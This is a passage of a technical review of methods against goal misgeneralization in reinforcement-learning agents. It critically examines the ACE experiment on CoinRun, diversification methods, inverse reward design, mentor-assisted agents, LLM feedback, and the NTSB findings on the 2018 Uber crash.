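Disagreement does not guarantee that any of the predictors is right. With two possible labels, 64 unlabelled frames have 2⁶⁴ possible labellings, or about 18 billion billion, and a flexible enough network could fit the training data while producing any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that 127 predictors could exist such that any two agree on at most half of these frames and none is right on more than half. In practice, two predictors are often enough because networks tend to learn features that are common in images rather than arbitrary labellings.

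That tendency can also lead to a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when a network can tell labelled images from unlabelled ones more easily than it can learn a different feature. If the unlabelled CoinRun levels had a different background, for instance, the second network could satisfy the objective without learning anything about coins, by fitting the labels on the old background and reversing the first network's predictions on the new one.

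DivDis has a similar weakness. A head that gives every unlabelled frame a 50% chance of reward has a mutual information of 0 with any other head. If the designer expects reward in half the frames, the head's balance penalty is also 0, because the penalty depends only on the average prediction. A designer can reduce the risk by making the labelled and unlabelled levels as similar as possible apart from the position of the coin.

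The features available to the heads depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with different network designs and different kinds of pretraining (earlier training on other images). The second-best choice was 10 to 20 percentage points worse than the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. The network that did best on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did badly in every case.

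The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and made two sets of unlabelled ones. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image-recognition network. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using ResNet18. Each network did well only with the set in which the proxy it preferred was always wrong.

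*HSFM* (2026) starts from the idea that networks often contain useful information about the intended feature but fail because of the decision rule they learn on top of it. If so, adding new heads to an existing network could be enough. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a pretrained network may have discarded the feature altogether, as a CoinRun agent's network may have done with the coin.

### Well-tuned ordinary training

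Diversification is one of several methods for making networks work on unfamiliar data, many of which have shown little benefit in careful comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods that train on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and are then tested on a new kind. Under equal conditions, no method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Their well-tuned version of ordinary training also beat all previously published results, though they do not claim that improvement is impossible.

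Later benchmarks gave similar results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that no method consistently did better than ordinary training on chest X-rays, and many did significantly worse. *ERM++* (2023) improved ordinary training through choices such as how long to train and which weights to start from. It gained more than 5% over earlier versions on a standard set of five datasets and beat the best specialized methods.

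Diversification also helped little on tests of this kind. On photographs of household items, D-BAT scored 51.1% and ordinary training 50.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Teney and colleagues used a dataset with four visual styles, training on three and testing on the fourth. The best of 64 networks averaged 84.2% with their penalty and 82.9% without it. They picked the best network by its accuracy on the test images, so these figures show what a perfect selection procedure could achieve.

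These comparisons make it important to check whether a reported gain comes from the new method or from a poorly tuned baseline. They are consistent with the large gains under complete correlation, where tuning cannot supply the missing information.

Tuning is also difficult because the designer has to choose settings without knowing the right answers in the new environment. Lee and colleagues tested this on the standard bird dataset, which includes some exceptions to the correlation. When they tuned DivDis for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 62.5% for JTT, an earlier method that gives extra weight to examples a first network gets wrong. When they tuned for worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the spurious feature, DivDis scored 85.6% and JTT 86.7%.

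On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, DivDis scored 55.0% whether it was tuned for average or worst-group accuracy. JTT scored 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy and 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy. DivDis was therefore less sensitive to the choice of tuning measure, but a designer who already knew the spurious feature would have done much better with JTT.

Some more recent benchmarks omit diversification. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its method with eight others on five datasets with spurious correlations, but none of the eight trains predictors to disagree. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) considers complete correlation, where some combinations of label and spurious feature never occur in training, but it corrects the gradients that update a single model.

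## The ACE experiment on CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues fitted several candidate goals to the same data for an agent that plays CoinRun. Their ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 59.13% for an agent with ordinary training. Neither agent received any true reward in these levels, but the ACE agent practised in them, and a person chose its goal from two candidates.

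### The procedure

The experiment had six steps:

1. The researchers trained an agent in the ordinary way on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Training took 200 million steps and also provided examples of situations with and without reward.
2. The agent explored 50 unlabelled levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right. The program saved the images from the first 50 steps in each level.
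3. The ACE algorithm compared these images with the labelled ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and picked the image that showed success.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins. The chosen candidate supplied the reward.
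6. The researchers tested the agent on 50,000 different levels, again with randomly placed coins.

The algorithm's input combined the last two frames, because a single frame does not show how the character is moving. The shade of a grey bar across the top indicated the agent's action.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that didn't use the person's choice. It trained on the average of the two candidates to hedge against picking the wrong one.

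A person's choice between two images gives the algorithm only one bit of information, but without it the algorithm had no way to find out which candidate was right. Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote that the agent will ultimately be able to make the choice itself, and they leave this to later papers. To do so, the agent would need some other clue to what the designer wants, such as a built-in assumption about which kinds of goals people usually have.

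### What the developers did not disclose

ACE is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues describe the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not how it separated the two candidates. They do not give its loss function or network design, or explain how it picked the two images for the person to compare.

They also do not report how accurately each candidate predicted reward. A candidate that usually detected the coin but sometimes classified a crate as one would have misled the agent during the extra training. The success rate reflects both these errors and any mistakes the agent made in pursuing the candidate.

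It is also unclear how many of the saved images showed the agent at the coin, at the end wall, or at neither. This matters because methods such as DivDis and D-BAT are sensitive to how often one feature appears without the other in the unlabelled data. The 50 levels provided at most 2,500 steps of play, and an agent may not reach the end of a level in 50 steps.

The researchers knew from earlier work that CoinRun agents confuse the coin with the right-hand end, so it was natural to look for two candidates. In a new task, a designer may not know how many candidates are needed.

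### The success rates

The baseline was a policy that ignored the screen and switched at random between three moves: right, right and up, and right and down.

| Agent | Human choice | Got the coin | Points above baseline | Missed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | None | 55.50% | – | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 | 40.87% |
| Prudent ACE agent | None | 65.42% | 9.92 | 34.58% |
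| ACE agent | One choice between two images | 71.70% | 16.20 | 28.30% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the ACE agent's result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". They calculate this from the gains over the baseline:

(71.70 − 55.50) / (59.13 − 55.50) = 16.20 / 3.63 ≈ 4.5

The ACE agent got about 21% more coins than the standard agent, not four times as many. It missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent. That is a reduction of 12.57 percentage points, or just under a third.

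The four-fold figure also depends heavily on the baseline. If the right-moving policy had got the coin in 50% of levels, the ratio for the same two agents would have been 2.4, and at 58% it would have been about 12.

A better baseline would be the rate at which the standard agent touches an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents only slightly exceeded that rate. If the same is true here, the baseline would be close to 59% and the ratio's denominator close to zero, making the ratio enormous or meaningless. The difference of 12.57 points does not have this problem.

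The prudent agent's success rate is roughly halfway between the other two, 6.29 points above the standard agent's and 6.28 below the ACE agent's. About half of ACE's advantage over the standard agent therefore did not depend on the person's choice. The abstract's statement that ACE uses no new reward information is true of the prudent agent without qualification.

### Turning back for the coin

A higher success rate could reflect better skills rather than a different goal, so Armstrong and colleagues also compared what the agents did in particular levels. In one level, the standard agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin. An agent that only moved right would not turn back, so this is good evidence that the extra training changed the agent's goal.

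Another level had monsters near the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' goals. An agent heading for the right-hand end has to get past the monsters, but one seeking the coin does not, because the level ends as soon as it touches the coin.

This explanation is plausible, but the standard agent stalled there, since it did not reach the right-hand end either. Some of the ACE agent's additional coins may therefore have come from levels where the standard agent got stuck, rather than from levels where it ran past the coin.

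Each example is a single level that the researchers selected, and they do not report how often the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed or how often it continued to the right without it. Counting these cases across the 50,000 test levels would give stronger evidence.

### Has ACE solved CoinRun?

The results support the claim that 50 unlabelled levels and one human choice were enough to make an agent seek the coin noticeably more often. This is a more modest claim than the paper's title, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

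The improvement is too large to be an accident of which levels the test included. The standard error of each success rate is about 0.2 percentage points. For the ACE agent, for example, it is

√(0.717 × 0.283 / 50,000) ≈ 0.002

The difference between the ACE and standard agents is around 40 times its standard error of about 0.3 points.

But this measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test levels. Armstrong and colleagues report one success rate for each kind of agent and don't report how much it varies between training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents developed different preferences when only the random seed changed, so another run of the CoinRun experiment might give a different result. ACE's two candidates might also vary between runs, and in some runs neither might correspond to the coin.

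Three further agents would make the result easier to interpret:

- An agent that trained for the same 100,000 extra steps on the true reward. If it also got the coin in about 72% of levels, the learned candidate would be about as good as the real reward function. A much higher rate would suggest that errors in the candidate held ACE back.
- An agent that trained for the same 100,000 steps on the rejected candidate, reaching the right-hand end. It would show how much of the improvement came from practice in the new levels. The standard agent had no such practice.
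- An agent that trained on the true reward in levels with randomly placed coins from the start. It would show what success rate is achievable.

Practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the original training. It might still have helped the agent with situations that rarely arose before, such as having to move left.

The achievable success rate is probably well above 72%. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that, with enough training levels and time, their algorithms could learn a near-optimal policy for every level. This is only a rough guide, because the coin was always in its usual place in their levels, and a coin on an awkward ledge may be harder to reach. Shah and colleagues trained agents on the true reward with varied coin positions, but they used a different algorithm and network, so their scores can't be used as an upper limit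 for ACE. A designer who needs ACE would not have the true reward in the new levels, but researchers testing ACE in a game can use the true reward to judge how well it works.

The published figures also don't show why the ACE agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. If it died or got stuck in 25% of levels, for example, it ran past the coin in only about 3% and had almost stopped pursuing the wrong goal. If it died or got stuck in only 5%, it still ran past the coin in about 23%.

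### The developers' replies and hopes

Armstrong and colleagues anticipated the question of whether the standard agent already avoided goal misgeneralization, since it got the coin in most levels. They use their baseline and examples to argue that it touched the coin mainly in passing. They note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two papers used different baselines, and considered their scoring method reasonable. This supports comparing an agent's success rate with that of a right-moving policy, but it does not supply the missing comparisons.

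The developers tested ACE on only one game and call this "a good start". They expect it to work on many other tests of goal misgeneralization because it does not depend on a particular kind of network, and they think it could eventually scale to a full solution. The mazes and the keys-and-chests game would be natural next tests. Keys and chests would be a rather different challenge because reward in training already depends on opening chests, not collecting keys.

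Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 exploration levels. The company was aiming for "zero-shot" learning, in which the system infers the right goal the first time it is given unfamiliar data. He also hoped people could use ACE to inspect what an agent takes its goal to be, perhaps with a language model describing the goal in words. The pair of images in the CoinRun experiment is a simple version of this, since it lets a person see what each candidate rewards.

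### The company's announcement and the press

Aligned AI launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. Kahn reported that when the company announced the CoinRun result, it had recently raised $730,000 from angel investors at a $24 million valuation.

In its press release *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Aligned AI claimed to be the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. The benchmark has no pass mark, so it is unclear what this means. The company also said that ACE "figures out to go for the coin, even without new reward information", but did not mention that a person had chosen between the candidates.

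Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, predicted in the release that the advance would help autonomous cars drive on unfamiliar streets and robots work in unforeseen environments. The experiment provides little evidence for this, because it changed only the position of one object in a simple game.

Kahn's article in *Fortune* differs from the technical paper on three points that affect how impressive the result looks:

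- Kahn compared the agents with one "just performing random actions". The baseline did choose at random, but only among moves to the right. An agent choosing among all the game's actions would probably make much less progress and get fewer coins.
- He attributed the 59% success rate to the previous best software. Armstrong and colleagues trained this agent themselves, following Langosco and colleagues' ordinary method. They did not compare ACE with other methods for separating candidate goals.
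- He described ACE as testing which of its hypotheses best accounts for the new data. Levels without rewards cannot settle this. In the experiment, either a person chose or the agent trained on the average.

### The 2018 Uber crash

Kahn illustrated the danger of spurious correlations with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. According to Kahn, Uber's training data had shown pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software had learned to identify crosswalks instead of pedestrians.

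The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its findings do not support this explanation. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. However, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and continued to track her, classifying her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

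The NTSB attributes the system's failure to predict her path to its design, which made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Several design decisions combined:

1. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as stationary.
2. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as traffic normally does.
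3. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.
4. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

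The NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the system did not assign an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This is hard to reconcile with Kahn's statement that the software had only learned to identify crosswalks.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and weak state oversight. It did not list unrepresentative training data, and the idea that such data might have contributed to the wrong classifications is speculation.

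Kahn also suggested that zero-shot learning of the right objective would have saved the woman. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The company told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The test was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other changes, so the result does not show which change accounts for the improvement.

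### ACE after 2023

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the CoinRun result. Without the algorithm, other researchers could reproduce the baseline and the standard agent but not the main result. Gorman told Kahn in 2023 that a patent was pending. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, but no published application for ACE has been found.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later version of the algorithm for classifiers, which makes two predictors disagree on unlabelled data. Aligned AI partly funded the work. The new tests use image and text classifiers, and it is unclear whether the CoinRun agent used the same loss function, so the 2023 experiment remains the main evidence about ACE in a game-playing agent.

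In the published version, two output heads learn the same labels. For each batch of unlabelled examples, the program then does the following:

1. It uses the heads' current predictions to estimate how likely they are to disagree on each example. It considers the two kinds of disagreement separately: the first head predicts "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse.
2. For each kind, it selects the examples where that disagreement is most likely.
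3. It trains the heads to make the disagreement more definite on the selected examples and ignores the others.

Suppose these heads predicted reward in CoinRun, and the program selected a frame as showing the right-hand end but not the coin. The loss for that frame would be

loss = −ln p_end − ln (1 − p_coin)

where p_end and p_coin are the probabilities of reward that the two heads predict. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.58. It approaches 0 as the first prediction approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. A head that predicts 0.5 for every frame, which can satisfy DivDis, would still incur a loss here.

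The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples where the two underlying rules disagree. This bound determines how many examples the program selects. With a bound of 1% for each kind of disagreement, it would select 10 frames of each kind from a batch of 1,000. Selecting so few should suit CoinRun, where most frames show neither the coin nor the end of the level.

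Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules achieves the lowest possible loss if, for each kind of disagreement, the lower bound is no higher than the true rate. With D-BAT's penalty, the correct pair achieves the lowest possible loss only at a mix rate of 100%, and with DivDis's penalty and balanced rules, only at 50%. The result does not guarantee that training will find the correct pair, since other pairs may have an equally low loss. In ordinary training, too, the correct rule achieves the lowest possible loss, yet training often finds the wrong one.

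A lower bound that is too high forces the heads to disagree on examples where the correct rules agree, while one that is too low may do too little to separate them. On the standard bird dataset, which includes some exceptions to the correlation, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with a lower bound of 0.5 but only 53.9% with one of 0.1. DivDis scored 67.7%, but its results varied enough between runs that the gap from ACE's better result could be due to chance. Ordinary training scored 51.1%.

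A designer can try many lower bounds and choose the highest one that does not greatly increase the loss on held-out data. This requires no labels from the new environment. But Daniels and colleagues used the true mix rates and test results to decide how large an increase to accept, and they do not know whether their threshold will work for other datasets.

They also tested ACE on a problem closer to recovering an intended goal. A language model had to tell whether a good outcome had really occurred or whether someone had tampered with the measurements to make it look that way. The proxy here is "the measurements look good", just as it is "reach the right-hand end" in CoinRun. A specialized method did best on both datasets, but ACE came within one percentage point of it on one, without using the measurements that might have been tampered with.

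As with DivDis and D-BAT, the heads may disagree over unrelated features. To reduce this risk, Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with methods that make the network's internal representations of the labelled and unlabelled data more similar.

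## Choosing among candidate goals

After a method produces several reward functions that fit the training data, the designer must decide which the agent should act on. The designer can ask a person, have the agent hedge between the candidates, let the agent ask for help during play, or describe the goal in words.

### Asking a person

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates. Finding the right one among k equally likely candidates takes about log₂ k bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. For example, eight candidates take three questions. ACE needed only one bit because its algorithm had already cut the list to two.

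Each question has to show a situation where the remaining candidates differ. The two-feature version of CoinRun had four candidates: "end", "coin", "both" and "either". Two frames are enough to separate them:

1. The first frame shows the character at the right-hand end but not touching the coin. If the person says it deserves reward, "end" and "either" remain. If not, "coin" and "both" remain.
2. The second frame shows the character touching the coin somewhere else. A yes rules out "end" and "both", and a no rules out "coin" and "either".

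A designer who wants the coin answers no, then yes, which leaves only "coin". Asking about a frame from an ordinary training level, where the character touches the coin at the right-hand end, would not rule out any of the four candidates because they all predict reward there.

Many answers provide less than one bit of information. If the designer already considers "coin" 90% likely and "end" 10% likely, asking which is right yields 0.47 bits on average. If the two are equally likely but the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the answer yields 0.53 bits.

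A short list of candidates can also depend on a strong assumption. Suppose n features are all present whenever the agent is rewarded in training and all absent otherwise. The training data then show whether reward is given for only two of the 2ⁿ combinations of features, which leaves 2^(2ⁿ − 2) possible reward functions, or 4 for two features and 64 for three. With ten features, identifying one function would take 1,022 yes-or-no questions. If the designer assumes that the goal depends on exactly one of the ten features, four questions are enough. But if that assumption is wrong, the questions will lead to a wrong candidate unless the person answering can reject them all.

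### Hedging between two goals

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can look for a plan that does reasonably well under every candidate. Two common rules are to maximize the average return over the candidates and to maximize the return under the least favourable one.

For example, suppose the coin lies halfway along a CoinRun level. The agent can reach the coin in 100 steps and the right-hand end in 200, and returning from the end to the coin takes another 100. Each candidate goal gives a reward of 10 points, once, and the discount factor is 0.999. The agent has a 60% chance of surviving the stretch beyond the coin each time it crosses it, in either direction.

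| Plan | Return under "coin" | Return under "end" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the coin | 9.05 | 0 | 4.52 | 0 |
| Go to the end and stay | 0 | 4.91 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Go to the end, then return to the coin | 2.67 | 4.91 | 3.79 | 2.67 |

Averaging favours going straight to the coin, while the worst-case rule favours the detour. If the second half of the level were safe, the detour would earn 7.41 under "coin" and 8.19 under "end", and both rules would favour it.

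Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that serves both goals must run past the coin, reach the end and come back. This may partly explain why the prudent ACE agent, which trained on the average of its two candidates, got fewer coins than the ACE agent that used the person's choice. The prudent agent had an incentive to pass the coin and could die or get stuck before returning. This is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues do not explain the difference. Another possibility is that the learned "end" candidate gave reward for every frame at the wall, in which case staying there could bring more reward than going back.

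Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximizing expected reward over several reward functions is the same as maximizing their mean. An agent that averages in this way behaves as if the mean were its known goal, so its uncertainty does not make it more careful.

The worst-case rule makes the agent careful, but it ignores how likely each candidate is. One far-fetched candidate can rule out a plan that scores well under all the others. The rule also depends on the zero point of each candidate's reward scale. Suppose action 1 earns 6 under candidate A and 1 under candidate B, while action 2 earns 3 and 5. The worst cases are 1 and 3, so the agent picks action 2. Adding 10 to every reward under B doesn't change which action is best under B, but the worst cases become 6 and 3, so the agent picks action 1. Averaging the rewards across candidates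 picks action 2 both times.

Comparing regrets would avoid this problem, because a constant added to every return cancels out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead measure each candidate's reward relative to a reference point, such as the agent's starting position or its typical behaviour in training. If the reference point is the starting position, an agent that is very unsure what is good tends to stay where it is.

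### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed these ideas for a designer who writes a faulty reward function. They treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and they interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Their basic assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

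V is the average true reward that an agent following the written reward function would earn in the training environment, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because it means comparing the written function with every other function the designer could have written, and working out how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of alternatives. The other works out how an agent would behave in training under the written function, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as though the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

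"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map had no lava, so the written reward function gave no reliable value for it. A robot that followed this function literally might drive through lava in the test map. Under inverse reward design, many values for lava remain possible, because they would all have led to the same behaviour in training.

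Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and crossing one saves steps worth 2 points. Crossing gains 2 points on average but loses 8 in the worst case, so a robot that maximizes its average score would cross, while one that plans for the worst case would go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for this reason, and their robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally.

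A second version of Lavaland is closer to CoinRun because the written reward could rely on either of the robot's two sensors, just as a CoinRun agent can rely on either the coin or the end of the level. The sensors agreed about every type of ground in training, but in the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

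Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by taking the worst case separately at each step, rather than once for the whole route. In a CoinRun level with a moved coin, this would give the agent no reason to act. If the candidate goals "coin" and "end" each give a reward of 10 or 0, the worst case would be 0 at every step, because the character is never at both at once. Taking the worst case over the whole route would still favour the detour that reaches both.

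In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a label for its type of ground. The method still reduced the number of runs that entered lava. It worked less well when the designer trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and targets and based the reward on the classifier's output. The classifier had no category for lava and could label it a target.

The method can find the true reward function only if the candidates include it or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features and had to solve a planning problem for each candidate, which would be difficult in CoinRun. The PPO agents in CoinRun also have no explicit reward function to plan with, so they would need further training on the inferred reward function.

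Worst-case planning also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Later work, such as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), builds on the same assumption about designers. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the original method's caution as a preference for actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

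### Asking for help during play

An agent could also wait to ask for help until it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used PPO to train a "weak" agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

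Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how uncertain the weak agent was about its next move:

- The probability of its most likely action is low.
- The logit of that action is low. (Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.)
- The probability of the action it actually picked is low.
- The logit of the action it picked is low.
- The entropy of its action probabilities is high, meaning that they are spread over many actions.

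They set the thresholds using the ordinary training levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks for help when that probability is lower than in 80% of training steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin at a given rate of asking for help.

The weak agent did better with any of the five rules than on its own, even when it rarely asked for help, and the rules did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. In CoinRun, the expert can still turn the agent around at the wall, but in other tasks the mistake could be irreversible by then.

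The same problem appears in how often the agent asked. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, it made requests in about 20% of steps in both training and the test levels, and the rates also matched at other percentiles. It would have asked more often in the test levels if moving the coins had made it noticeably less certain.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign that an observation is unusual. One version received the game image, and the other received the features in the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network. The feature version did clearly better than the image version, which barely beat the uncertainty rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

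However, neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as anomaly detection. Trinh and colleagues suspect it worked because it spread requests over the whole level. If an agent spends 10 steps near the coin and asks at 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one expert action there. The detector that used the network's features also spread out its requests, but these had no apparent connection with the coin.

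Trinh and colleagues do not report deaths and stalls separately, so some of the extra coins may have come from the expert saving the agent from a saw or freeing it from behind a crate.

### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins to find out how well an agent could do if it asked an expert for help at the right times. At each step, a helper policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One policy used the game image as input, and the other used only the features from the weak agent's network. Both did much better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. Neither is a practical remedy, since they were trained with the true reward in the new levels.

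| What the helper policy saw | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy that saw the image learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. The other policy had the same incentive but asked for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy that could not detect coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not capture whether a coin is present. If so, no rule that relies on those features can recognize a misplaced coin.

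This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. The evidence is still indirect, because a policy may fail to use information that is present in the features but hard to extract. The second policy's rates also differ between frames with and without a coin. Ledges could explain this difference if they were less common in frames with a coin, but Trinh and colleagues do not report how often ledges appear in each kind of frame. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect the coin from the features.

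Hilton and colleagues did find features that responded to coins in an earlier CoinRun agent. The two results are compatible because they come from different agents and possibly different layers. A network can detect coins in an early layer and discard that information by the second-to-last layer, where information matters only for choosing the next move.

Trinh and colleagues blame PPO for failing to capture things not immediately relevant to the reward. This seems too broad, since their expert also trained with PPO and learned to collect coins that had been moved because its training levels were different.

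### When to hand over control

Some of the same researchers continued this work in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". In it, a coordination policy decides at each step whether a novice or an expert acts. The policy has no access to the expert or the test environment during training.

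For each step under the expert's control, the benchmark deducts α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in a CoinRun level that takes 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α at 0.5, each step of help reduces the reward by 0.05, so 40 steps reduce it by 2 points. With α at 1, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues score each method over a range of values for α.

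A good threshold is hard to choose without the expert, so the researchers simulate the test. A deliberately undertrained novice stands in for the novice, the fully trained novice stands in for the expert, and both play training levels. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used this simulation.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and none was best in more than 3 environments. Asking for help at random, with a rate chosen in the simulation, was again surprisingly strong. They also trained coordination policies directly on the test environments, like Trinh and colleagues' helper policies. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with the raw observations than with only information from the novice's network. A network trained only to perform a task on its own does not seem to be a good guide to when it needs help.

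The benchmark includes CoinRun, but its test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and Danesh and colleagues do not describe moving the coin. CoinRun therefore tests whether an agent recognizes that it lacks the skill, not whether it has the wrong goal. The simulation has the same limitation, because an undertrained novice fails from lack of skill rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. Even without a moved coin, CoinRun was one of two environments where replacing the simulation with real test results brought a notable improvement.

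### A language model as judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the person with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They used the maze where a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a region at the upper right, whose size they varied from 1 (always in the corner) to 10. In testing, it could be anywhere. The method had five steps:

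1. An agent trained with the ordinary reward for 50 million steps.
2. GPT-4 received text versions of 300 of its attempts and suggested ways in which the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
3. The researchers followed its suggestion and placed the cheese all over the maze. They recorded 158 attempts there, without using the true reward.
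4. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these attempts. It favoured whichever attempt came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
5. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes.

The reward model adds up a reward for each step of an attempt. It predicts that the judge will prefer attempt 1 with probability

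σ(total reward of attempt 1 − total reward of attempt 2)

where σ is the same function as in Brown and Young's preference scores. A difference of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 0.88.

The new agent did better in testing than an agent trained only on the ordinary reward at seven of the ten region sizes (2 to 7, and 9), with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1 because the agent never trained in the mazes where GPT-4 compared its attempts. In the mazes where it did train, the corner always contained the cheese, so a penalty for running to an empty corner had no effect. With slightly larger regions, the cheese was sometimes just outside the corner, so the penalty could take effect.

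GPT-4 was much better at judging paths than at solving mazes. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory consider this gap promising for supervising systems more capable than their supervisor. However, half the paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored 50% on the judging task. A newer model would probably judge more paths correctly, but it would not help at size 1.

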